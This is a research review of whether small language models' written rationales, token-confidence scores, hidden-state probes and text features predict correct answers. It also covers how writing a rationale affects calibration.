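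Language models can't yet reliably replace such readers. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and two open models of 70 and 72 billion parameters did poorly at spotting flawed reasoning behind right answers. When Samineni and colleagues had GPT-4o label errors in a small model's solutions, its labels matched human ones only 57.8% of the time. Both studies used older models, and current ones are probably better at this.

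Outside mathematics, a wrong answer may contain no faulty inference. *From Small to Large* prints explanations from a smaller and a larger Qwen model for the same medical question. The two explanations have the same length and form and are equally confident, but they differ on one anatomical fact. The paper calls this the typical form of a wrong answer among the models it tested, though it gives only this one example and no rate. Still, when a question depends on one recalled fact, there is little room for an error that a non-expert could see.

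A small model can also be confident in a faulty step. *Beyond the Fork* (Cui, 2025), a blog post by a computer science student, compared Qwen2.5-3B with the stronger Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems. Wrong solutions contained more tokens that the smaller model was confident about but the larger one assigned low probability. Many of the most extreme cases were formatting symbols, so part of the disagreement was about style.

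Wrong answers usually come with flawed text, at least in mathematics, but that text may not look wrong. How many errors are visible depends mainly on whether the model runs properly and whether training has removed its loops. At temperature 0, 76% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses on AIME looped, so if few looping responses reach an answer, loops must account for at least three-quarters of its errors. When a small model runs properly and no longer loops, most of its errors are likely to be fluent, and a reader who trusts every tidy rationale will accept them.

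### Right answers with flawed reasoning

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) makes the strongest case that right answers often come with flawed rationales. Advani collected 10,734 rationales from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, ARC's science questions, and HotpotQA. In the paper's example, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes "80 × 0.2 = 12". The model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but the two errors cancel out and 12 is the correct answer.

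Language models acting as judges scored each step of a rationale 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. The rationale's integrity score is the average of its step scores, and a rationale that scores below 0.8 counts as flawed.

| Question set | Mistral-7B, % of right answers with flawed reasoning | Llama-3-8B, % | Qwen2.5-7B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.3 | 59.2 | 62.7 |
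| ARC | 45.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| HotpotQA | 60.5 | 59.4 | 83.8 |
| Average | 50.2 | 55.2 | 69.3 |

Advani validated the score by checking on 500 steps whether three judges agreed with one another. The measure was Fleiss' κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judges' agreement score was 0.657, which corresponds to about 83% agreement if chance alone would produce 50%. That is respectable, but it shows only that the judges applied similar standards. Three judges that were all too strict would agree just as well, and Advani reports no comparison with human experts.

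There are several reasons to think they were too strict. One is that a single flaw can make a short rationale miss the threshold. One wrong step in a four-step rationale lowers the score to 0.75, and one partial flaw in a two-step rationale is enough to do the same.

The paper's appendix also describes a different procedure from the main text, with different judges. These judges were asked whether a step was "fully and correctly supported" by a supplied context, and could answer only yes or no. Under that rule, a true fact from the model's memory would fail if the context didn't include it. This could help explain why the rates are highest on HotpotQA, where the model has to supply facts.

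Other researchers found far fewer flaws. Experts found errors in only 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers that Zheng and colleagues collected, while Advani's judges faulted 44% to 63% on the same set. Samineni and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. They found no error behind about 85% of its right answers to problems it had previously got wrong, and up to 96% of those to problems it had already got right. Their GPT-4o judge was unreliable, but it was hardly lenient. Under its instructions, a solution with the right answer about the price of acorns counted as flawed because it did not write out a division. The models differ across these studies, but a model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to reason several times better than models with 7 or 8 billion, so most of the gap probably comes from the scoring.

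On harder problems, flawed reasoning behind right answers is common even when experts judge it. Zheng and colleagues found that the share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Invalid traces behind right answers also became more common in iGSM as the problems grew longer.

Model size seems to matter less than difficulty. Zheng and colleagues saw no model with a notably higher rate than the others. Wang and colleagues had people check correct answers to AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had fewer flawed solutions, as a share of those answers, than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, with fewer skipped steps and logical errors, apparently because its specialised training mattered more than the larger model's 68 billion extra parameters.

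Advani also tested whether two common remedies improve the score, measuring the change in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). Giving the models relevant text to work from raised the score by 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K and by 0.51 to 0.93 on HotpotQA, but had almost no effect on ARC. Asking them to critique their own reasoning usually lowered it, by 0.14 to 0.33. Advani suggests that models of this size can't really reflect on their work, and instead produce text that resembles reflection and adds new errors.

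Both results may partly reflect how the score works. According to the appendix, the relevant text was the supporting sentences for HotpotQA and a correct breakdown of the solution for GSM8K and ARC, not search results. If the judges checked steps against the same text, a model could raise its score by copying it. Self-critique adds sentences that a judge might mark as unsupported, which would lower the average even if the solution were no worse.

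For easy arithmetic, then, right answers mostly come with sound reasoning, and Advani's 50% to 69% is best read as the share that fails a strict test. On competition problems, a flaw in the rationale is much weaker evidence against the answer, since up to half of the right answers have one. Visible breakdowns are a better warning than subtle flaws, but many right answers have them too. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was right about half the time without an intact trace, so a missing rationale is a good reason to check its answer but doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

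## How well do measurements of the rationale predict a right answer?

When a small model runs properly, most of its errors are fluent and easy for a reader to miss. A program might still catch some by computing a score from the probability of every token, the model's internal values, or statistics about the wording. AUROC measures how well such a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a score detects mistakes, because the score may only detect hard questions. Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard one ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A score of 1 for every attempt at the easy question and 0 for every attempt at the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90, yet it doesn't distinguish right attempts from wrong ones at the same question. A user could still use it to identify hard questions, but not to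 choose between attempts at a question or to see that a rationale had gone wrong.

### From token probabilities to a score

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all tokens, and p is the probability of each. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and two others have 0.25 each, H = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. If the model is certain of one token, H is 0.

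Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a measure that needs only the k most probable tokens:

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k) / k

C is high when the runners-up are improbable, although its minus sign makes it look like a measure of uncertainty. With k = 2 and natural logarithms, C is 2.3 for probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, and 0.8 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4.

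C can mislead when a model splits its probability between two tokens, such as + and ×. With k = 20, C is 12.5 if the split is even and each of the other 18 tokens has a probability of one in a million. C is only 5.6 if one token has a probability of 0.95 and the other 19 share the rest evenly.

Average trace confidence, the mean of C over all the tokens in a rationale, can be high even when one step is wrong. Suppose C is 2 at the five tokens where the model picks the wrong operation and 10 at the other 95. The average is (95 × 10 + 5 × 2)/100 = 9.6, so this rationale would rank above a sound one with C at 9.5 throughout.

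To avoid this, Fu and colleagues average C over a sliding window and use the lowest window average as the score for the whole trace. With a five-token window, the flawed rationale scores 2 and the sound one 9.5. Fu and colleagues also use the mean of the lowest tenth of the windows, and "tail confidence", the average of C over the last 2,048 tokens.

However, their windows are 1,024 or 2,048 tokens long. Five bad tokens would lower the average of a 2,048-token window by only 0.02, so these scores detect long uncertain stretches rather than single slips. A short rationale for a school word problem fits inside one window, so its lowest window score is the same as its average over the whole rationale.

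Another score is the agreement among several sampled answers. If a model attempts the letter problem five times and answers 312 three times and 624 twice, the agreement on 312 is 3/5 = 0.6, and a majority vote picks 312. A confidence-weighted vote instead adds up the trace confidences behind each answer. If trace confidence is 9 for each of the two rationales for 624 and 5 for each of the three for 312, 624 wins by 18 to 15.

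Answers can also agree when the rationales don't. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, asked R1-Distill-Qwen-7B where the multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four outputs gave New York, but one rationale was about Smith Barney, another about Ogilvy, and the third about a "Smith & Nance". Their detector, RACE, therefore penalizes contradictions between rationales as well as disagreement between answers.

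### Filtering attempts by confidence

Fu and colleagues sampled 512 attempts at each problem, kept the most confident 10%, and took a weighted vote among them. The smallest model in their main results is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. HMMT and BRUMO are mathematics contests, like AIME.

| Test | One attempt, % correct | Majority vote, % | Vote weighted by average confidence, % | Top 10% by lowest windows, % | Top 10% by tail confidence, % |
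|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 80.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 62.8 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 74.0 |

This is useful evidence because the vote compares attempts at the same problem, so recognising hard problems can't improve it. On HMMT, which has 30 problems, using tail confidence corrected about four more wrong answers.

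The benefit depended on discarding most of the attempts. When Fu and colleagues kept 90% of them, the vote improved by at most 0.3 points. The table also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from looking at part of the trace instead of all of it, because the average-confidence column involves no filtering. But in a separate plot of HMMT traces, confidence in the lowest windows and in the tail separated right answers from wrong ones better than average confidence did.

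Filtering can lower accuracy when a model is confident in a wrong answer. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's GPQA score in one of the two versions. With the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, filtering by tail confidence lowered the HMMT score from 92.9% to 88.9%.

The method also requires a lot of computation. A version that uses fewer tokens completes 16 attempts, uses them to set a threshold, and stops any later attempt whose current window scores below it. This version cut the 8-billion-parameter model's token use by 64% to 78% on the four contests and never did worse than the full majority vote. It still used 124 million tokens on AIME 2025, or about 4 million per problem.

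The gains did not carry over to a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) tested the same filters on 128 attempts per question from that model.

| Method | GSM8K, % correct | MATH, % | MMLU science and mathematics, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Top 10% by lowest windows | 92.0 | 92.7 | 73.3 |
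| Top 10% by tail confidence | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| NeuralConf | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

Liu, Liu and Ran blame the smaller number of attempts, since keeping 10% of 128 attempts leaves only about 13 votes. But the most confident attempts may also have been no better than the rest. Comparing the result with a vote among 13 randomly chosen attempts would distinguish between the two explanations.

NeuralConf, the paper's own method, is a small neural network that receives only the curve of C over the last 2,048 tokens, without the question, the rationale's words or the answer. It learned to separate right from wrong traces on all three question sets, and did so better than tail confidence at every curve length. The parts of the curve near the end were the most informative, which makes sense if the last number written nearly settles the answer, as the prefix interventions on small models suggested.

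Much of this separation may reflect how difficult the questions are, because the AUROC pools attempts at different questions. The vote removes this effect by comparing only attempts at the same question, and there NeuralConf beat the simple majority by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, or one or two of the 300 test questions. However, the vote can miss improvements in the scores, because better scores can't change the result when most attempts already agree on the right answer.

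On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions with plausible wrong options, NeuralConf predicted whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer was right only modestly better than chance. It did much better for the 7-billion-parameter version.

### Uncertainty as a series

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, kept more of the shape of the curve and tested five models, all small. At each token they measured three things:

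- the entropy H;
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose;
- an estimate of how much p would vary if training had produced slightly different parameters, which they calculate from the gradient of p.

The second measure, p(1 − p), detects ties that entropy can miss. If one token has a probability of 0.95 and the remaining 0.05 is spread evenly over 49,999 tokens, the entropy is about 1.07 bits. An even split between two tokens gives almost the same entropy, 1 bit. But p(1 − p) is 0.0475 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

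Each measure was computed both for the next token and for the model's eventual answer, which gives six curves. Five numbers describe each curve: its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier, logistic regression, used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right. The baseline, self-certainty, is essentially the average trace confidence.

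| Model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K, 30 numbers, AUROC | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, 30 numbers | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |

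On GSM8K, the fuller description beat the average for every model except Qwen3, and the average was useless for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. On ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems with unusual words, neither score did much better than chance for the 0.5- and 1-billion-parameter models. One possible reason is that these models often guessed, and nothing in a rationale can predict whether a guess will be right.

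Uncertainty was usually higher throughout wrong rationales and fell less as they went on. On the gradient-based measure, steps in wrong rationales seemed less familiar from training than steps in right ones, but wrong answers seemed more familiar than right answers. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the model takes poorly supported steps to an answer that resembles its training data. This would fit self-grounding in a familiar answer, although the gradient is only an approximate measure of familiarity.

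They also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens and suggest that software could stop bad attempts early. But an ordinary model can finish a GSM8K rationale in fewer than 300 tokens, so for some of the five models the first 300 tokens may be most of the text.

The study excluded responses that never reached an answer, including about 10% of the two reasoning models' responses, so its scores mostly reflect errors in responses that didn't visibly break down. It also used only one attempt per question, so it can't rule out that the classifier learned to recognise hard questions.

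### The model's internal activity

A probe trained on internal values can use information that never affects the next token's probability. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) gave models pairs of next steps, one true and one false, such as coral polyps catching plankton (true) and performing photosynthesis (false). They looked for attention heads whose activity differed between the two. The best single heads distinguished true steps from false ones with up to 85% accuracy, and the researchers combined the most informative heads into a predictor.

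The study's highest AUROCs, 0.89 to 0.94 on four question sets, come from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 judging final answers without any working, so they don't concern rationales. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the plain probability of the answer scored slightly higher (0.949 against 0.937).

Chen, Hu and Hong used the predictor to choose each step as small models wrote their rationales. LLaMA2-7B's average score over five tasks rose from 49.6% with an ordinary rationale to 53.3%, but voting over several attempts reached 52.7%. The average for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters rose from 75.3% to 77.6%, compared with 76.7% for voting, though its GSM8K score fell from 85.3% to 84.0%.

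Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked how much a model's internal values add to its visible text. They trained a probe on the internal values of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as the models worked on hard mathematics problems. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using only eleven features of the text reached 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B.

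They then sorted the wrong traces by what had gone wrong. From many points along each trace, they had the model continue 8 or 16 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. On some problems, the model had almost no chance of a right answer from the start. Other traces were recoverable until one wrong step, and the rest stayed recoverable to the end.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe assigned at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the traces that one step had ruined, nearly the same share of the hopeless traces, and 47% of those that stayed recoverable. It therefore did worst on the errors that were hardest to recover from. This pattern may depend on the training method, because a differently trained probe on the same internal values tended to rank the ruined traces below the recoverable ones. No single probe located the ruinous step better than a rule that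 guessed a late step based on the trace's length.

A measurement can also detect an error without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong result in an earlier step of arithmetic problems and tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A probe could tell planted errors from correct steps with an AUROC above 0.98, but it was close to chance at predicting which of those errors would lead to a wrong final answer.

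Token probabilities barely reflected the planted errors. Goel and colleagues tried six measures, including the highest entropy and the lowest top-token probability in the response, and none of those they report exceeded 0.70. Once a wrong number is in the text, a model can apparently continue from it with confidence. However, the models had not made these errors themselves, and they may be less confident when making their own mistakes.

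### Scores that use only the words

Text-only scores come closest to the idea that nonsense reveals a wrong answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, built one called TRACT, based on the idea that sound reasoning settles while faulty reasoning wanders. It takes ten rationales for the same question and combines eleven simple features in three groups:

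| Group | Examples of signs of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Many question marks; wordy steps; steps that stop developing |
| Structure | More hedging towards the end; increasingly irregular step lengths; one rationale with far more steps than the others |
| Content | Rationales that share few words at their midpoints or ends; the same name in step after step |

TRACT compares the vocabulary of two steps by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in either. If one rationale ends with "12 times 52 pages" and another with "6 times 52 pages", they share three of five words, so their overlap is 0.6 and their disagreement is 0.4.

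The content group was the most predictive in mathematics and science, with an AUROC by itself of 0.80 on MATH-500 and 0.68 on GPQA. On causal questions, the structure group was best, at 0.66. The strongest signal thus seems to be disagreement between rationales, which is closer to voting than to spotting nonsense in a single text. TRACT also gives only one score per question, so it can rank questions by how likely the model is to fail but can't identify the bad attempt among ten.

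Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested whether detectors depend on the reasoning. In one test, they replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the steps unchanged. In another, they deleted the sentence that states the answer. For Gemma-3-27B on a task about tracking swapped objects, RACE scored 0.76 in the first test and 0.55 in the second, while TRACT scored 0.77 in both.

TRACT is stable partly because it is designed to ignore answer sentences. But users have no reason to object to a detector that relies on the final answers. Averaged over four question sets, TRACT's AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 across five models, and combining it with the best other detector raised the range to 0.75–0.88. The detectors that most consistently helped TRACT measured agreement among answers. The four open models each had at least 27 billion parameters, and the fifth model was Amazon's Nova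 Pro.

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers were doing in classroom transcripts, such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for reasons, and briefly explain each label. A classifier then predicted whether each label was right from the words of its explanation alone. It was correct 81.1% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.83.

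F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true positives it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.807 × 0.854 / (0.807 + 0.854) = 0.83

The reported figures imply that about 54% of the test cases were positive, so a classifier that called every case positive would score about 0.70.

Much of the rest may come from recognising which label the model chose. Words like "verbatim" suggest that the model chose "restating", a label that is easy to get right. When Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each label, F1 was 0.78 for restating but only 0.48 for pressing for reasons and 0.46 for getting pupils to relate to one another's ideas. The random split could also have put different models' explanations of the same utterance in both the training and test data.

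Wrong explanations contained more hedges ("might", "could") and more words like "think" and "realize". Right explanations were usually shorter and contained more causal words (0.18 per 100 words, compared with 0.12). These averages are of little use for judging a single explanation, because at 0.18 per 100 words, a 22-word explanation would contain a causal word only about once in 25 cases.

Hedging also predicts errors only weakly in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026). Models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the others. But three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so the AUROC was only 0.56.

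### Mistakes or hard questions?

Wrong rationales tend to be long, but so do rationales for hard questions. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four question sets. The two distributions overlapped too much to judge an individual trace by its length.

Part of the link between length and correctness remains among attempts at the same question. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) sorted the attempts at each MATH problem into five groups by length. On the hardest problems, reasoning models' shorter attempts were right more often than their longer ones.

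*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared the wording of right and wrong traces while holding the question, the model and the trace length fixed. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.435 more hedges per thousand characters but showed no clear difference in repetition. On another task, wrong traces were more repetitive but showed no clear difference in hedging. Some features of the text therefore accompany mistakes and not just difficulty, but which features do so may vary by task.

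### Cost, access and results for small models

The scores differ in how well they work and in what they need. In the table, "labelled examples" are rationales whose final answers someone has already marked right or wrong.

| Score | Needs | Extra cost per answer | Results for models under 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none | AUROC 0.49 to 0.73 on GSM8K, 0.55 to 0.62 on ProntoQA |
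| Uncertainty over the trace | Token probabilities, gradients, labelled examples | Repeated extra passes through the model | AUROC 0.73 to 0.81 on GSM8K, 0.52 to 0.80 on ProntoQA |
| Filtering by weak stretches or tail | Token probabilities, many attempts | Up to 511 more attempts | Up to 14 points above majority vote at 8 billion; below it at 1.5 billion |
| Confidence curve alone | Token probabilities, labelled examples, many attempts for voting | 127 more attempts | 0.3 to 0.7 points above majority vote at 1.5 billion |
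| Hidden-state probe | Internal values, labelled examples | Little | AUROC 0.81 on hard mathematics at 4 and 8 billion |
| Eleven text features | Text, labelled examples | Almost none | AUROC 0.78 at 4 billion, 0.77 at 8 billion |
| TRACT | Text of ten attempts | Nine more attempts | None |
| Words of a stated reason | Text, labelled examples | Almost none | None |

The rows come from different tasks, so a higher number doesn't always mean a better score. The compute a method needs also depends on how much of it someone uses. Grünefeld and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.788 on GSM8K for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 using only next-token entropy, which needs no gradients, compared with 0.807 using the full set of measurements. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, entropy alone gave 0.717 and the full set 0.783.

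Only Subhnil and colleagues compared predictions from internal values with predictions from text alone on small models' rationales for the same problems. The internal values added just 0.03 to 0.04, so most of what their probe could predict was available from the text. But the text classifier had to learn from labelled examples. It used features such as the number of sentences, the position of the answer and how often the model checks or backtracks, which would not strike a reader as nonsense.

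## Does writing a rationale make the model overconfident?

The simplest confidence score is the probability a model assigns to its final answer. If the model answers immediately, a low probability is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. If it writes a rationale first, the probability means something different, because the model computes it with the rationale in its input, and the rationale usually already points to an answer.

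### A wrong answer with 95% confidence

Suppose a model writes a good rationale for the letter problem 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time it overlooks the word "twice" and ends with 312. Suppose also that it gives the answer its rationale points to 95% of the time, and never answers 312 after the good rationale. By the conditioning formula,

p(312|x) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.285

However, p(312|x,r) after the faulty rationale and p(624|x,r) after the good one are both 0.95, so a user who sees a single attempt can't use the score to tell the right answer from the wrong one. The model's uncertainty was about which rationale to write, p(r|x), and a single finished rationale doesn't show it. Drawing many samples would show it, because 624 would come up in about two-thirds of them and 312 in just over a quarter.

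The 95% figure is an accurate prediction of what the model will write next, but it is overconfident when someone reads it as the chance that 312 is right.

### Rising confidence, right or wrong

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured this probability at successive points in the traces of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and two larger GPT-OSS models. They gave each model the first tenth of its own trace, then the first two tenths, and so on, and made it choose an answer letter each time. Confidence rose along the trace whether the letter was right or wrong. Early in the trace, the models were 5 to 15 percentage points more confident in right letters than in wrong ones on GPQA-Diamond, and 10 to 30 points more confident on MMLU-Pro. By the end, the gap had shrunk towards zero for every model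 except Qwen3-8B, where a formatting quirk distorted the results.

Some of the added confidence was justified, since accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. Confidence can also rank right answers above wrong ones even when the gap between their averages is tiny. If every right answer had a probability of 0.999 and every wrong one 0.99, the gap would be less than a percentage point but the AUROC would be 1.

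*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured the ranking itself. The table compares immediate answers with answers given after an ordinary step-by-step rationale. Its entropy is calculated over the answer options only.

| Model and test | Accuracy, % | Fall in entropy | AUROC of the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
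| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 97.7 | 72% | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2 → 95.0 | 49% | 0.798 → 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 54% | 0.800 → 0.761 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 93% | 0.782 → 0.702 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3 → 72.4 | 93% | 0.731 → 0.683 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 87% | 0.718 → 0.642 |

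With a rationale, the distilled model was more certain than Llama but less accurate on all three tests. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had found that the probability of distilled models' final answers rises during their rationales, and much of that rise seems unwarranted given the distilled model's lower accuracy.

AUROC may also have fallen because the rationale changed which errors remained. On ARC-Challenge, Llama made about 111 errors without a rationale and 27 with one. If the rationale mostly corrected the errors the model had been least sure about, the remaining errors would be harder to detect even if the rationale had not inflated the model's confidence.

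Cheng and colleagues also tested eight published error detectors on open-ended questions and news summaries, using four models, three of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Asking for a rationale lowered the AUROC in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. This is a modest majority, since a prompt with no effect would lower it in about half. Detectors based on token probabilities got worse more often than those that compare several samples. Perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to its own text, got worse in 64 of 96 comparisons, while the two sample-based detectors got worse in 48 and 56.

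### Length or commitment?

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found the same inflation in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters. The paper measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if a score puts every wrong answer below every right one and 0 if it does no better than chance. These are the small models' results on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about diagrams and other images.

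| Model | Accuracy, % | Ranking by the answer's probability | Ranking by agreement among 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, immediate answer | 34.7 | 0.317 | 0.237 |
| Gemma3-4B, rationale | 41.9 | 0.202 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, immediate answer | 63.6 | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rationale | 70.4 | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 80.3 | 0.011 | 0.767 |
| InternVL3-9B, immediate answer | 63.7 | 0.747 | 0.532 |
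| InternVL3-9B, rationale | 62.6 | 0.153 | 0.699 |

The version of Qwen trained to reason was the most accurate, but the probability of its answer was almost useless for ranking. On this test, agreement became more useful with a rationale. On pet breeds, where the rationale helped accuracy little or not at all, both answer probability and agreement got worse for all three prompted models.

Welch and colleagues found that longer rationales went with lower confidence after controlling for whether the answer was right, presumably because models write more when a question is hard. This suggests that length isn't behind the inflation. Confidence did rise with the number of times the rationale mentioned the eventual answer, even among wrong answers, an effect they call implicit answer conditioning.

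They then hid every mention of the final answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's rationales and recalculated that answer's probability. On OK-VQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs, the ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for immediate answers. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Because the answers stayed the same, a change in which errors remained can't explain this improvement, though it might explain Cheng and colleagues' result.

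Masking recovered much less on MathVista, where it raised the score from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 for immediate answers. A rationale can commit the model to an answer without stating it, as "12 × 52" does in the letter problem. Masking may also break the calculation.

Calibration also mostly worsened when confidence was measured by the answer's probability. Welch and colleagues sorted answers into ten confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This average gap grew in 11 of the 12 combinations of small model and test. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, it grew from 0.047 to 0.200. When confidence was measured by agreement, the gap shrank in all 12 combinations.

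### When every sample makes the same mistake

Agreement between samples reflects the model's uncertainty about which rationale to write only if the model sometimes writes a different one. If it overlooked the word "twice" every time, 95% of the samples would give 312, and a majority vote would select that wrong answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines such cases strictly. An error is self-consistent if the model's most probable response is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.8 in each sample will appear in all 15 only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁵). At 0.95 this happens 46% of the time, and at 0.99 it happens 86% of the time. The samples were drawn at a fairly low temperature of 0.5, which makes agreement more likely.

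Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose in *How Language Models Fail* that such errors are committed failures, in which the model locks onto a wrong path early in the trace and can then repeat the same wrong answer across samples. In the other kind of failure, uncertainty builds up throughout the trace, and samples should disagree.

To tell the two apart, they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from token probabilities, using either the whole trace or only its first 128 to 2,048 tokens. They counted the failures as committed when an early portion gave better predictions than the whole trace. This happened in 14 of 23 combinations of model and test, including three of the four for Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model.

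The evidence for early commitment is weak. The early portion's advantage averaged only 0.013 in PR-AUC, a measure similar to AUROC that suits rare failures. In most of the 14 combinations, the advantage was within statistical error. Thoria and colleagues report that all 14 showed an advantage, but they had used that advantage to classify the combinations, after picking the best of up to six early portions.

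They also didn't directly measure whether committed models repeat their wrong answers. When they drew 15 samples per question from three models on GPQA-Diamond, agreement among the samples predicted failures far better than the token probabilities of a single trace did (PR-AUC of about 0.78 versus 0.42). One of the three models was Gemma 4 31B, whose failures on that test they had classified as committed. A model might commit to a wrong path early in every trace, but to a different path each time.

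Repeated errors still limit voting, especially for recalled facts. Cheng and colleagues asked a model for Walter Matthau's first film. The right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another. Those few correct samples were a useful hint, but a vote probably would not have picked the right film.

### Can a model state its confidence better after reasoning?

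A user can ask the model how sure it is instead of using the answer's probability. The model then gives its estimate after writing the rationale, so the estimate could reflect false starts and unchecked steps in the text.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models state their confidence with better calibration than non-reasoning models, and that their calibration improves as the rationale unfolds. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when given three examples of slow, exploratory thinking in the prompt. Qwen3 was much better calibrated in thinking mode than when it wrote a rationale with thinking mode off, so calibration seems to depend on the kind of rationale.

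A result from a large model suggests the opposite. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in published scientific statements. On statements from the UN's climate panel, its overestimate grew from 6% to 21.3% as its thinking budget rose from zero to 384 tokens. However, estimating how sure a panel of scientists was is a different task from estimating whether one's own answer is right, which is what the other study measured.

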